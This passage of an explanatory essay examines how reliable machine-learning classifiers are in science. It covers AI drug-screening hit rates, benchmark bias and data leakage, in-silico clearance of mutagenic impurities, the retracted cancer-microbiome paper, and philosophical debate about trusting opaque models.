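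This hit rate is lower than AtomNet's, but the two are hard to compare. CACHE required two different assays and used a single difficult protein, while most of AtomNet's academic hits passed one assay at one dose.

The organisers had asked for compounds with a new basic structure. More than 85% of the picks had one, but 27 of the 28 confirmed compounds contained a ring system already known to bind to the protein. The organisers could not further confirm the one clear exception, because the team that picked it did not choose close relatives of it for the second round. Compounds without the known ring system may bind poorly to this protein, since its pocket evolved to hold a molecule with a similar ring.

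Trained models had no clear advantage. Seventeen of the 23 teams used machine learning, but only three of the seven best methods did. The other four relied on explicit physical models or on people. A volunteer playing an online puzzle game designed one successful compound, although specialists checked the design with software before submitting it.

The assays missed some binders too. The organisers also soaked crystals of the protein in each of the 1,739 compounds and used X-rays to see which ones attached. Of the 44 that did, only half had shown clear binding in the earlier tests. Three of the others passed when the team retested them.

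The first challenge was no easier. *Cache*, an account by one of its teams, reports one hit in the first round and four more possible binders in the second. A different kind of assay gave partial support to only one of these hits.

Teams that start from well-studied proteins can do much better. The review *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery* describes a program that designed new compounds for the adenosine A2A receptor, which already had many known binders. Eight of the nine compounds the team made were active. The review also notes that researchers have tested most programs of this kind only on computers, so the published successes may not be typical.

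### Halicin and later antibiotic searches

In a search for antibiotics reported in 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*, found that 120 stopped its growth, and trained a neural network on the results. The network then scored about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. Of the 99 highest-scoring ones that were not in the training set, 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing. The team also tested 63 of the lowest-scoring compounds, a kind of comparison missing from the AtomNet study, and only two worked.

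Half of the compounds the network picked worked, roughly ten times the rate of about 5% among the training compounds. That base rate was already high, which partly explains the network's high success rate.

The team chose one of the 51, a compound originally studied for diabetes, because it looked unlike existing antibiotics and seemed likely to be safe. They named it halicin and used it to treat infected mice. They also applied the network to more than 107 million other compounds and tested 23, of which eight stopped at least one species of bacteria from growing.

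In 2023 a team that included Stokes used a model to pick 240 compounds and tested them against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections. Nine worked, including abaucin, which is active against that species but few others. In 2025 Aarti Krishnan and colleagues used trained models to design new compounds and made 24 of them. Seven killed bacteria or stopped their growth, and two of these also reduced infections in mice. No regulator has approved any of these compounds as an antibiotic, and many compounds that work in mice later fail in people.

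| Search | Compounds tested | Share that worked | Evidence for a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomNet, company projects | About 440 for each of 22 proteins | 6.7% | Repeated at several doses |
| AtomNet, academic projects | About 85 for each of 296 proteins | 5.5% | One dose |
| CACHE, third challenge | 1,739 for one protein | 1.6% | Two assays and several doses |
| Halicin, existing drugs | 99 | 52% | Bacterial growth |
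| Halicin, larger search | 23 | 35% | Bacterial growth |
| Abaucin | 240 | 4% | Bacterial growth |

### Why benchmark scores misled

Before these laboratory tests, many trained models had scored nearly perfectly on benchmarks, which are collections of compounds labeled as binding or not binding to a protein. One of the most popular, DUD-E, covers 102 proteins. For each compound known to bind one of them, it adds about 50 decoys, real compounds that its creators assumed would not bind. The decoys match the binders in general properties such as weight, but have different structures to make binding unlikely.

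Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, examined neural networks that were given a three-dimensional picture of each compound in the protein's pocket. The networks scored about as well when the team removed the protein from the picture, and those scores could not have depended on how the compound fitted the protein.

The benchmark's design meant that a network could separate known binders from decoys by structure alone. Known binders often resemble one another, because chemists tend to make many variations on a successful compound, and the decoys had to look different from them. Separating compounds this way does not help in a real search, where most inactive compounds have not been chosen to look different from the active ones.

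The review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* describes a simple check, which is to train one version of the model without the protein and another without the compound. If either does nearly as well as the full model, the benchmark probably rewards a shortcut.

Some developers have moved to LIT-PCBA, a benchmark in which laboratories have tested the inactive compounds too. *A Unified Hierarchical Multiscale Fusion Framework for Drug–Target Affinity Prediction* uses it for this reason and calls it unbiased. But in 2025 Huang, Knight and Naprienko found identical and very similar compounds in its training and test sets, so a model can still score well by memorising.

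### When the assay is wrong

Some compounds appear to work in many unrelated assays because they glow, react with almost any protein or disturb the chemicals used for detection. Chemists call them pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which up to 95% of the initial hits from high-throughput screening were false. They filtered out likely PAINS before testing and later excluded any compound that was active against more than one target. Chemists can't rely on such filters alone, since some approved drugs contain chemical groups that the filters look for.

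A classifier trained on uncorrected assay results can learn to pick compounds that interfere with the assay. Its picks will then pass the assay because of that interference, so passing doesn't confirm the predicted activity.

Assays on living cells can mislead in other ways. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested thousands of existing drugs on infected cells, and many seemed to stop the virus. *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2* (Tummino, Rezelj and colleagues, 2021) argued that many of these drugs had no specific effect on the virus. They caused phospholipidosis, a build-up of fatty molecules inside the cell that can hinder the virus in a laboratory dish.

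These drugs have a positively charged end and a greasy end, which makes them collect in the cell's recycling compartments. Across the 23 drugs of this type that the team tested, including hydroxychloroquine, those that caused more phospholipidosis, a buildup of lipids in the cell, also had stronger antiviral effects. Drugs that act on the same proteins but don't cause phospholipidosis did not stop the virus. Repeating the assay at several doses would not have exposed the problem, because the false effect also grows with the dose.

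Diesendorf, Roll and colleagues (2023) dispute the explanation in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis is not correlated with the inhibition of SARS-CoV-2*. In human lung cells, chloroquine and trimipramine caused phospholipidosis but did not stop the virus, while fluoxetine stopped it. They conclude that the antiviral effect depends on the type of cell. On either account, success in one cell line is weak evidence that a drug will help patients. *Experimental and machine learning-based exploration of repurposed drugs* reports tests of more than 5,000 drugs for phospholipidosis. It also describes a classifier trained to predict the condition, so that chemists can be wary of such drugs before running a screen.

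### Clearing an impurity without a test

Drugs contain traces of the chemicals used to make them and of the products formed as they break down. If an impurity is mutagenic, meaning it causes mutations in DNA, even a small amount might add to a patient's risk of cancer. The standard check is the Ames test. Scientists take bacteria that cannot grow without a particular nutrient, expose them to the impurity, and count how many mutate and start growing without the nutrient.

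The international guideline ICH M7 often lets manufacturers rely instead on the pair of prediction programs mentioned in the first section. The US Food and Drug Administration uses the version titled *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023). If an impurity lacks adequate test data, the manufacturer should predict its Ames test result with both a rule-based program and a statistical one, usually a classifier trained on past Ames results.

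If neither program finds a warning in the chemical structure, the guideline calls this "sufficient to conclude that the impurity is of no mutagenic concern", and the FDA recommends no further testing. The companion *Questions and Answers* (2023) says this applies when a patient takes no more than 1 milligram of the impurity a day.

If an impurity has a warning, the manufacturer can do an Ames test, whose result overrules the prediction, or keep the impurity below a safe limit. For long-term treatment the limit is usually 1.5 micrograms a day, chosen to keep the theoretical added risk of cancer below 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime. If the drug itself has the same warning in its structure and has passed an Ames test, the manufacturer can treat the impurity as harmless.

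A cleared impurity doesn't have to meet the limit for mutagens. If both programs miss a mutagen, a patient could in principle take up to 1 milligram of it a day, about 670 times the usual limit. The FDA says the mutagen limit rests on very cautious assumptions and that exceeding it does not necessarily increase the risk of cancer.

### How often the programs miss a mutagen

Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, collected predictions and Ames results for 15,886 chemicals from companies' private collections. Developers had generally not used these chemicals to build the programs. Both programs gave a clear answer for 10,083 of them:

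| Statistical program | Rule-based program | Chemicals | Mutagenic in the Ames test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Warning | 1,253 | 59.7% |
| No warning | Warning | 499 | 37.5% |
| Warning | No warning | 353 | 24.7% |
| No warning | No warning | 7,978 | 8.1% |

Both programs cleared about 646 mutagenic chemicals, or about 39% of all the mutagens in the table. Still, only about one in twelve of the chemicals that both programs cleared was mutagenic, because most chemicals in the collection were harmless to begin with. A clear result from both programs only lowered the chance that a chemical was mutagenic from about 17% to 8%.

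The error rate for real impurities may be lower. Companies have tended to test impurities that already looked suspicious, which probably raised the share of mutagens in the data. If only 5% of impurities were mutagenic and the programs performed equally well, about 2.3% of the impurities they cleared would be mutagens. Amberg and colleagues also point out that the Ames test can give different results when repeated, so some of the apparent misses may be laboratory errors.

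The programs have improved since the guideline appeared in 2014. Honma (2025) says in *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* that early versions detected fewer than half of the mutagens among new kinds of chemicals, and that average accuracy has since reached about 85%. But accuracy is a weak measure here, because a program that labeled every chemical in the companies' collection harmless would have been 83% accurate.

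### What expert review adds

The guideline lets manufacturers ask an expert to review any prediction, but does not require a review when both programs give clearly negative results. Expert review matters more when a program cannot make a reliable prediction because the impurity is too different from the chemicals used to build the program. Even one such result prevents automatic clearance. The expert can then compare the impurity with similar chemicals already tested in laboratories, look for parts that could react with DNA, or run another program.

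Amberg and colleagues describe an impurity that the rule-based program did not flag and the statistical program could not assess. A third program gave an unclear result but highlighted an oxime, a group containing nitrogen and oxygen. Experts found that the most similar tested chemicals with this group were mutagens, so they did not clear the impurity.

FDA reviewers examined predictions for 519 impurities in 2016 and 2017. They changed 2.1% of the negative results to positive and 4.2% of the positive results to negative. Of the unclear results, they changed 61% to negative and 11% to positive. Expert review therefore mostly settles unclear cases and seldom overturns a clear negative. It probably catches few of the mutagens that both programs miss.

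Experts may also disagree. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* notes that the guideline gives no method for reaching a judgment. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop where specialists compared their approaches on 20 compounds chosen because they were difficult.

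### Why regulators accept a negative but chemists test a positive

The two decisions start from opposite base rates. Most impurities are not mutagenic, so a prediction of "harmless" agrees with what was already likely. A prediction of "active" needs stronger evidence, because very few compounds bind to a given protein.

Predicting whether a compound binds to a protein is also harder than predicting whether it reacts with DNA. The same warning signs of a reaction with DNA apply to very different molecules. Binding depends on the precise shapes of the compound and the protein, and a small change to the compound can stop it from binding.

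An impurity can also be hard to test because, as Honma explains, it may be unstable or present in amounts too small for chemists to isolate enough of it. But anyone who wants to develop a hit into a drug has to make the compound anyway, so testing it adds little to the cost.

But a false hit is much easier to discover than a wrongly cleared impurity, because it fails in the next experiment. If the programs wrongly clear an impurity, nobody has a reason to test it, and a few extra cancers among many thousands of patients would be almost impossible to trace. The low number of known failures is therefore weak evidence that the rule is safe. The best evidence comes from collections like the one Amberg and colleagues used, where laboratories had tested the chemicals anyway.

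The programs also cannot assess impurities that nobody has thought to look for. In 2018 regulators found NDMA, a carcinogen, in the blood-pressure drug valsartan. A program would easily have flagged NDMA, but the manufacturer had not realised that its process produced any. NDMA is a nitrosamine, and nitrosamines are so potent that the usual limit does not apply to them. According to Honma, the next revision of the guideline will use the structure of nitrosamines to estimate how strongly they cause cancer.

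### The FDA's draft rules for AI models

In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a seven-step process for showing that a model is credible for a specific use. The company defines the question and the model's role, assesses the risk, and plans and carries out tests. It then documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

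The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. In one of the draft's examples, a model alone determines which patients can safely go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but it has less influence because staff also independently measure a sample from each batch, which can reveal the model's mistakes.

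The FDA's draft guidance sets no general threshold comparable to astronomy's 99%, and it does not cover the search for new compounds. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the guidance applies only to models that support regulatory decisions about safety, effectiveness or quality, so a company can use any classifier to choose which compounds to test. The guidance was still a draft in September 2026, according to Vaibhavi M.'s *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI Model Credibility* (2026).

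## Re-analyses that led to retraction

Researchers sometimes present a classifier's accuracy as their evidence that two groups of samples differ, with no further experiment to test the claim. Mistakes in such claims tend to surface only if somebody re-analyses the data, whereas a false hit in drug screening usually fails in the next experiment. Re-analysis exposed mistakes in a 2020 *Nature* paper about microbes in tumours, which the journal retracted four years later.

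### Microbes in 33 cancers

Biologists have known for decades that a few microbes cause cancer, as human papillomavirus (HPV) does in the cervix. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues at the University of California San Diego made the broader claim that most major types of cancer have their own mix of microbes.

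The San Diego team used The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive of genetic sequences from tumours, normal tissue and blood. Other scientists had built it to study human genes, but the sequenced fragments, called reads, can come from any genetic material in the sample. The team set aside the reads that matched the human genome and searched the rest for microbes with Kraken. This program assigns a read to a microbe if at least 31 letters in a row match a genome in its database, and it is not a trained classifier. The search produced a table of counts for 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples.

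The team then trained classifiers on the table, each to distinguish one type of cancer from all the others. Most were 95 to 100% accurate, and the team reported a distinctive signature for 32 of the 33 types. Other classifiers separated tumours from normal tissue, or identified a patient's cancer from microbial DNA in the blood. In a smaller experiment, the team distinguished 100 cancer patients from 69 healthy people by the microbial DNA in their blood plasma.

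These results suggested that a blood test for cancer might be possible. Knight had co-founded Micronoma to develop one, and by August 2023 the company had raised $17.5 million, according to The New York Times (2023). The US Food and Drug Administration had agreed to speed up the development of Micronoma's lung cancer test.

### Seaweed bacteria and a shrimp virus

Abraham Gihawi, a researcher at the University of East Anglia, at first found the paper impressive. He changed his mind after looking at which microbes the classifiers relied on. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, listed the most important one for each of several cancers:

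| Cancer | Most important microbe | Where it is normally found |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenal gland | *Hepandensovirus* | Crustaceans |
| Bladder | *Leucothrix* | Seaweed |
| Eye (uveal melanoma) | *Thalassomonas* | Diseased coral |
| Colon | *Tritimovirus* | Cereals |
| Prostate | *Ignicoccus* | Hydrothermal vents in the sea |

The letter also questioned the accuracy figures. Only 0.44% of the samples were adrenal cancer, so a program that labeled every sample "not adrenal cancer" would be right 99.6% of the time. In the San Diego team's most strictly filtered data, only five of the 33 classifiers were significantly more accurate than a program that always gave the more common label. This is a harsh test, because a classifier that finds most cases of a rare cancer can still be less accurate than such a program if it produces a few false positives. But one of the five that passed was the adrenal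 classifier, which depended mainly on the crustacean virus.

The odd organism gave Gihawi a reason to check the counts, though it didn't prove that the result was wrong. He checked them with a group that included Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, where Kraken was developed. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reported two errors and argued that either was enough to invalidate the original paper.

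### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Many human reads fail to match the human genome on the first attempt, for example because the reads are of poor quality or the reference is incomplete. Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from bladder, breast, and head and neck cancers with a newer, complete human genome. They found that an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads remained in each sample.

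Kraken should have classified these reads as human, but the San Diego team's database contained only microbial genomes. Many of these were drafts, and thousands of published draft genomes contain fragments of human DNA that their producers mislabelled as bacterial. Kraken could therefore match a human read to one of these fragments and count the read as bacterial. Some sequences occur a great many times in human DNA, so a single bacterial genome containing one of them can match hundreds of thousands of reads from one tumour.

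The re-analysis used a database that contained the human genome and, for bacteria, only finished genomes. In the bladder samples, it covered 37,258 counts of ten or more reads from the original paper. Of these, 98.5% were at least ten times too high, and 0.2% were within 50% of the new count. The average *Streptococcus* count fell from 560,000 reads per sample to 36.

To test the explanation, the critics searched the sequences from one bladder tumour against *Streptococcus* genomes alone, including draft genomes. They got 1,434,287 matches, 98% of which were human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database and repeated the search, the number fell to 10,792.

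### A value that marked the cancer

The classifiers could tell cancers apart so well mostly because of the second error, which the team made when it normalised the counts, rather than because the counts were inflated.

Several centres had sequenced the samples, and differences in their methods affected the data. The team tried to remove these effects in two steps. First, it used Voom, a tool designed for measuring gene activity in a single organism, where most genes show at least some activity. Most microbes are absent from most tumours, and Voom turned their zero counts into other numbers. The team then adjusted these numbers for technical differences, such as which centre had sequenced the sample.

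*Hepandensovirus*, the crustacean virus, shows the effect. Of the 17,625 samples, 17,624 had no reads from it, including all 79 adrenal cancers, and the other had two. After normalisation, 71 of the adrenal cancers had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A classifier could therefore label every sample at or below that value as adrenal cancer, which would correctly identify 90% of the adrenal cancers and mislabel 77 other samples. A sample picked at random has a 0.4% chance of being an adrenal cancer, but one that meets this rule has a 48% chance (71 out of 148), which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 200.

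The San Diego team replied that the normalised values differed by only 0.006. But the size of the gap makes little difference, because a decision tree can split the samples at any value that separates them.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested how well a classifier could perform using only such marks. They selected genera and samples for which every original count was zero, so the counts contained no information. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the San Diego team's code on 12,803 tumours. The typical classifier found 94% of the cancers it was looking for and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 classifiers did at least as well as the published ones.

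The critics could not say exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong. A likely cause is that cancer types were unevenly distributed across the sequencing centres. If one centre handles most of the samples of one cancer type, adjusting for that centre also gives those samples a signal that identifies the cancer.

### Why held-out samples did not reveal the errors

Testing a classifier on samples held back from training shows whether the patterns it learned also occur in other samples from the same source. Here they did, because the held-back samples had gone through the same normalisation and carried the same artificial values, and their human reads had matched the same mislabelled genomes. The high scores showed that the classifiers could identify cancers in this dataset, but not whether they used microbes to do so.

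The San Diego team had worried about contamination and discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data in its strictest analysis. But the filtering targeted microbes that had entered the samples from outside, and the crustacean virus was the most important feature in the strictest version. Looking up the original counts for the top few microbes would have exposed the problem in minutes. A test on tumours from a new hospital, processed separately, might also have exposed it, because a new sample would not have received the same marks.

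### The defence

Poore, who now publishes as Sepich-Poore, and most of the original team replied in the journal *Oncogene* with *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that they had never given the normalisation program the type of cancer. They also trained new classifiers within each of seven sequencing centres, one set on the original counts and one on the normalised counts. The two sets performed equally well and relied on similar microbes. Differences between centres can't help a classifier trained on data from only one centre, so this is a good argument that normalisation was not the only source of the signal. It doesn't support the role of *Hepandensovirus*, because a classifier can't learn anything from counts that are all zero.

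On the first error, the team found human DNA in only about 1% of the genomes in its database, and removing every affected genus made no clear difference to the classifiers. But the check may have missed some contamination, because a more sensitive method the team introduced in the same paper found twice as many contaminated genomes in the second database it had used in 2020. The team also objected that the critics had used a human genome that was not available in 2020, which is a fair defence of the researchers, though the old counts were still wrong.

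Their most important argument was that the conclusion held under better methods. They applied the critics' procedure to the whole archive, kept only 294 genera associated with humans, and could still tell cancers apart. For tumours with DNA data, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over cancer types, was 83%. Always guessing the most common type would have been right for 8% of the tumours.

This result shows that the microbial reads differ between cancers, but not that different microbes live in them. Bacteria from skin, laboratory kits and sequencing machines also get into samples, and different hospitals collected different cancers, so the contaminants could differ between cancers too. The team acknowledged that the cancers were unevenly spread across both hospitals and sequencing centres. Analysing each centre separately controls for differences between centres but not between hospitals.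 The team also scrambled the cancer labels and found that the classifiers then did much worse. But scrambling breaks the link between a cancer and its contaminants as well as the link between a cancer and its own microbes, so the test doesn't show whether the classifiers had relied on contaminants.

### The retraction and a paper that depended on the data

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, by which time it had 610 citations, according to Retraction Watch. The editors had sent the criticisms and the reply to expert reviewers, who confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". The notice doesn't list the affected findings. All the authors agreed to the retraction. Two months later, Knight told *The Wall Street Journal* that the retraction was warranted but that the paper's major conclusions were true (*Cancer blood test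 concepts may be based on flawed science*, Becker's Hospital Review). The re-analysis had covered the Atlas data but not the smaller plasma experiment, so nobody has shown that the experiment's 169 samples contained the same errors.

By then more than a dozen other studies had used the team's tables. In one of them, published in *Nature Communications* in 2022, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin trained models to predict how long patients would survive and how they would respond to drugs. After the *Nature* retraction, they repeated the work with updated methods. In *Retraction Note* (2025), they say they could not reproduce their original results, and they withdrew the paper.

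### What is left of the microbial signal

Salzberg's group then analysed all 5,734 Atlas samples with whole-genome DNA data, covering 25 types of cancer. It left out the RNA data that the San Diego team had included. The Atlas had mostly sequenced RNA molecules with a long tail that bacterial RNA lacks, so any bacteria in those data are almost certainly contaminants.

Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that half of the 2020 counts were at least 56 times too high. They found no evidence of a community of microbes in any of the cancers, and suspected that the most common species were mostly contaminants. *Science Translational Medicine* published the study in September 2025.

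The group did find microbes with known links to cancer. Of 64 cervical tumour samples, 50 had more than 1,000 HPV reads, compared with one of 66 non-tumour samples. ecancer also lists *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach cancer, and two bacteria linked to cancers of the digestive system.

Both sides had now published corrected tables. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), an independent team in China, compared them in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*. For about 20 of 24 cancers, the microbes in one table were more similar to those for the same cancer in the other table than to those for other cancers. The team concluded that the signatures are biological and not products of the software. The agreement makes a software error less likely, but both tables come largely from the same tumour samples, so bacteria that contaminated those samples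 would appear in both. The team also did not correct for differences between batches of samples.

Ma and colleagues also checked the tables against clinical tests for particular infections. Both tables agreed well with the tests for HPV, although the comparison covered at most 26 patients for each cancer, and poorly with those for *H. pylori* and hepatitis B. One table showed Epstein-Barr virus in stomach tumours, but the other showed it in none. The team found no more links between microbes and survival than in data with shuffled labels.

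*Recovering anaerobic bacterial genomes in saliva, tumour and blood whole genome sequencing* (October 2026) uses stronger evidence for a narrower claim. The team looked for six genera that earlier work had linked to aggressive prostate cancer. From 1,001 patients' data, they chose 247 samples with signs of these bacteria and assembled bacterial genomes that they estimated to be nearly complete. A stray piece of human DNA in a database can't produce a nearly complete bacterial genome, but a bacterium that entered the sample after surgery could.

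Ivan Vujkovic-Cvijin, who studies the microbiome, told The Hospitalist that many researchers accept that tumours of the skin, gut and mouth may contain microbes, because bacteria can easily reach them. Researchers disagree mainly about tumours deeper in the body. Knight says that later work has independently confirmed many of the bacteria his team found. Salzberg told MDedge that he can't prove there is no cancer microbiome, only that the ones the San Diego team reported were false positives.

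### Leakage in other sciences

The normalisation error is an example of leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They distinguish eight types in three groups:

- **Training and test data are not properly separated.** Researchers may have no test set at all, leave duplicates in both sets, or use the test cases to decide which measurements the classifier gets.
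- **The classifier uses information it should not have.** One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for high blood pressure.
- **The test cases differ from those the claim is about.** A study may claim to work on new patients but test on other images of the patients it trained on.

The marks on the cancer samples belong in the second group because the normalised values acted as a proxy for the diagnosis. The human reads are a different kind of error. Gihawi and colleagues point out in their letter that guidance on such pitfalls generally assumes that the things a classifier measures exist. Many of these microbes did not, so even perfectly separating the training and test data would not have helped.

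Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which scientists had looked for such errors in their own fields. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields, and the published version 294. By May 2024 the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Some of the reviews on it found errors in most of the papers they checked:

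| Field and year of review | Papers checked | Papers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 |
| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 |
| Genomics, 2022 | 41 | 23 |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 |

These figures don't give an error rate for science as a whole, because people tend to review fields where they already suspect trouble. The total of about 650 also undercounts affected papers, because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, and many errors are visible only in the code. Kapoor and Narayanan call the total "a vast underestimate" in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. An affected paper's conclusion may still be true, since leakage only means that its evidence is weaker than it seemed.

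To find out how much leakage can matter, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil wars. Four of the 12 papers they examined had claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better in any of the four. The two researchers now ask others to answer 21 questions about possible leakage before publishing, and say that answering them would have exposed all four cases.

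### Two other cases

In 2017 Marcel Just and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a classifier could recognise people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans. Participants thought about words such as "death" and "praise" while in the scanner. The classifier classified 31 of 34 people (91%) correctly. Timothy Verstynen and Konrad Kording later pointed out that the team had chosen the most useful words and brain regions using the same people on whom it measured accuracy. With so few participants and so many possible choices, some combination was bound to separate the groups well. The journal retracted the paper in 2023.

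A more recent case involved unverified labels. In late 2025 Springer Nature began to retract or remove nearly 40 publications describing neural networks trained on a public collection of children's photographs, labelled "autistic" or "not autistic". The collection's creator had taken the pictures from websites, and nobody could verify the diagnoses. A network could score well on such a collection by learning any difference between the two sets of pictures, even one unrelated to autism.

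### How long correction took, and who did it

| Finding | Published | Retracted | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes in 33 cancers | March 2020 | June 2024 | Outside researchers |
| Survival predicted from tumour microbes | May 2022 | 2025 | Its own authors, after the *Nature* retraction |
| Suicidal thoughts in brain scans | October 2017 | April 2023 | Outside researchers |

The main critique of the cancer paper appeared as a preprint in July 2023, more than three years into the four between publication and retraction. Salzberg told Retraction Watch that once his group began checking, it saw "almost right away" that there were huge mistakes. Anyone could have looked up the crustacean virus from 2020 onwards, because the San Diego team had published its tables and code, for which Gihawi and colleagues praised it. More than a dozen groups downloaded the tables and built on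 them without making that check.

The researchers who did re-analyze the data had unusual expertise. Salzberg's colleagues had developed the program that produced the counts and had published work on human DNA in bacterial genomes. Gihawi and his two co-authors studied bacteria in prostate cancer and had applied for a patent of their own in that area, which gave them a competing interest.

Astronomers refuted some of the false planets found in K2 data in only about a year, but they needed new observations, whereas critics of the cancer findings needed only the existing data and enough computing power. Re-analysing those data can show that a read is human, but if the read is bacterial, it usually can't show whether the bacterium lived in the tumour or came from the laboratory. Settling that requires fresh samples collected with controls for contamination. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology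 in colorectal cancer*, a review from September 2026, notes that there are still no internationally endorsed procedures for such work. Ma and colleagues report that researchers continue to cite and use the early tables.

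## Whether a reliable verdict that nobody can inspect justifies belief

The San Diego team's cancer classifiers scored well on held-back samples, although many of the microbes they relied on were not in the samples. A good test score therefore does not always justify believing what scientists conclude from a classifier. Philosophers have raised three main doubts: nobody can follow the computation, a method's good record may not apply to the case at hand, and a high probability may not be enough for knowledge.

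### Computations too long to check

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every part of it that bears on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if that person, being human, could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which carry out so many operations so quickly that no group of people could check them. A sceptic can turn this into an argument:

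1. To be justified in believing a result, a person must be able to check every step that matters to it.
2. Nobody can check every such step in a large computation.
3. So nobody is justified in believing the result of a large computation.

Humphreys argues for the second premise but does not draw the conclusion. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, state it in order to reject it. They distinguish two ways checking can fail. The steps may happen too fast for anyone to see, or a full record may exist but be too long to go through.

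Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that anyone can look up every number inside a trained network, but the numbers have no clear meaning in terms of the thing it classifies. Like a trained network, the explicit model vespa does far more arithmetic than anyone could check, but each of its steps represents something specific, such as the size of a simulated star.

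The first premise is too strong. Biologists relied on microscopes for about two centuries before anyone had a good theory of how they form images. Checking the steps also doesn't guarantee a true result. Astronomers could read the formulas in vespa, a program for validating planets, but still accepted small stars as planets because they had given it the wrong sizes for the host stars.

Inspection is still a good way to find mistakes, and it was how Gihawi came to doubt the cancer classifiers.

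But Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a classifier has limits. Reliability tests compare a model's predictions with what happens, and tests of an explanation compare it with the model, so neither shows whether the model works the way the world does. A flawless cancer classifier with an accurate list of the microbes it relies on most would still not show that those microbes live in tumours, because contaminants could separate the cancers just as well. This matters less for planets, since "this signal is a planet" is the prediction itself, not a claim about how planets work. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) similarly argues that opacity is a problem only for a narrow set of scientific goals, which doesn't include prediction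 if scientists have agreed standards for judging predictions.

### Suggestions and verdicts

Duede thinks the harm depends on what scientists do with the output. In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The mathematicians worked out which geometric measurements mattered most, guessed a formula, found counterexamples, corrected the formula and proved a theorem. The proof does not depend on the network, so it doesn't matter that nobody understands the network.

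His other example is less clear-cut. A network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than the standard theory did, which led researchers to three physical quantities that the theory had left out. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers, so the network may have revealed less new physics than it seemed to. They could check this by ordinary means because researchers had used the network only as a guide to where to look.

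Drug screening works the same way, since a compound has to pass a laboratory test whatever the network's score. But when the output is itself the finding, Duede holds that opacity prevents justification, because scientists would need to evaluate the reasons for the finding, and those reasons are inside the network. He regards accuracy on held-back cases as mere induction from past successes, which he thinks falls short of what most disciplines require. By that standard, nobody has yet justified belief in the planets and viruses that rest on a classifier's output alone.

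This seems too strict. Clinical laboratories let classifiers decide which sequencing calls can skip a second test because the second test agreed with the classifier in thousands of earlier calls. Few geneticists would call this induction unjustified. Duede does allow an exception if somebody can justify trusting a network without appealing to its inner logic or relying only on test scores, but he wrote in 2022 that nobody had established such a justification.

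In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) ask when neural networks can be trusted to analyse data from the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes. The team collects data faster than it can analyse them. It published its first image of a black hole in 2019 from data taken in 2017, and the image from the 2018 data did not appear until 2024. Neural networks could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder would trust them only where other methods provide independent checks on the results, and there they see little need for people to be able to interpret the networks.

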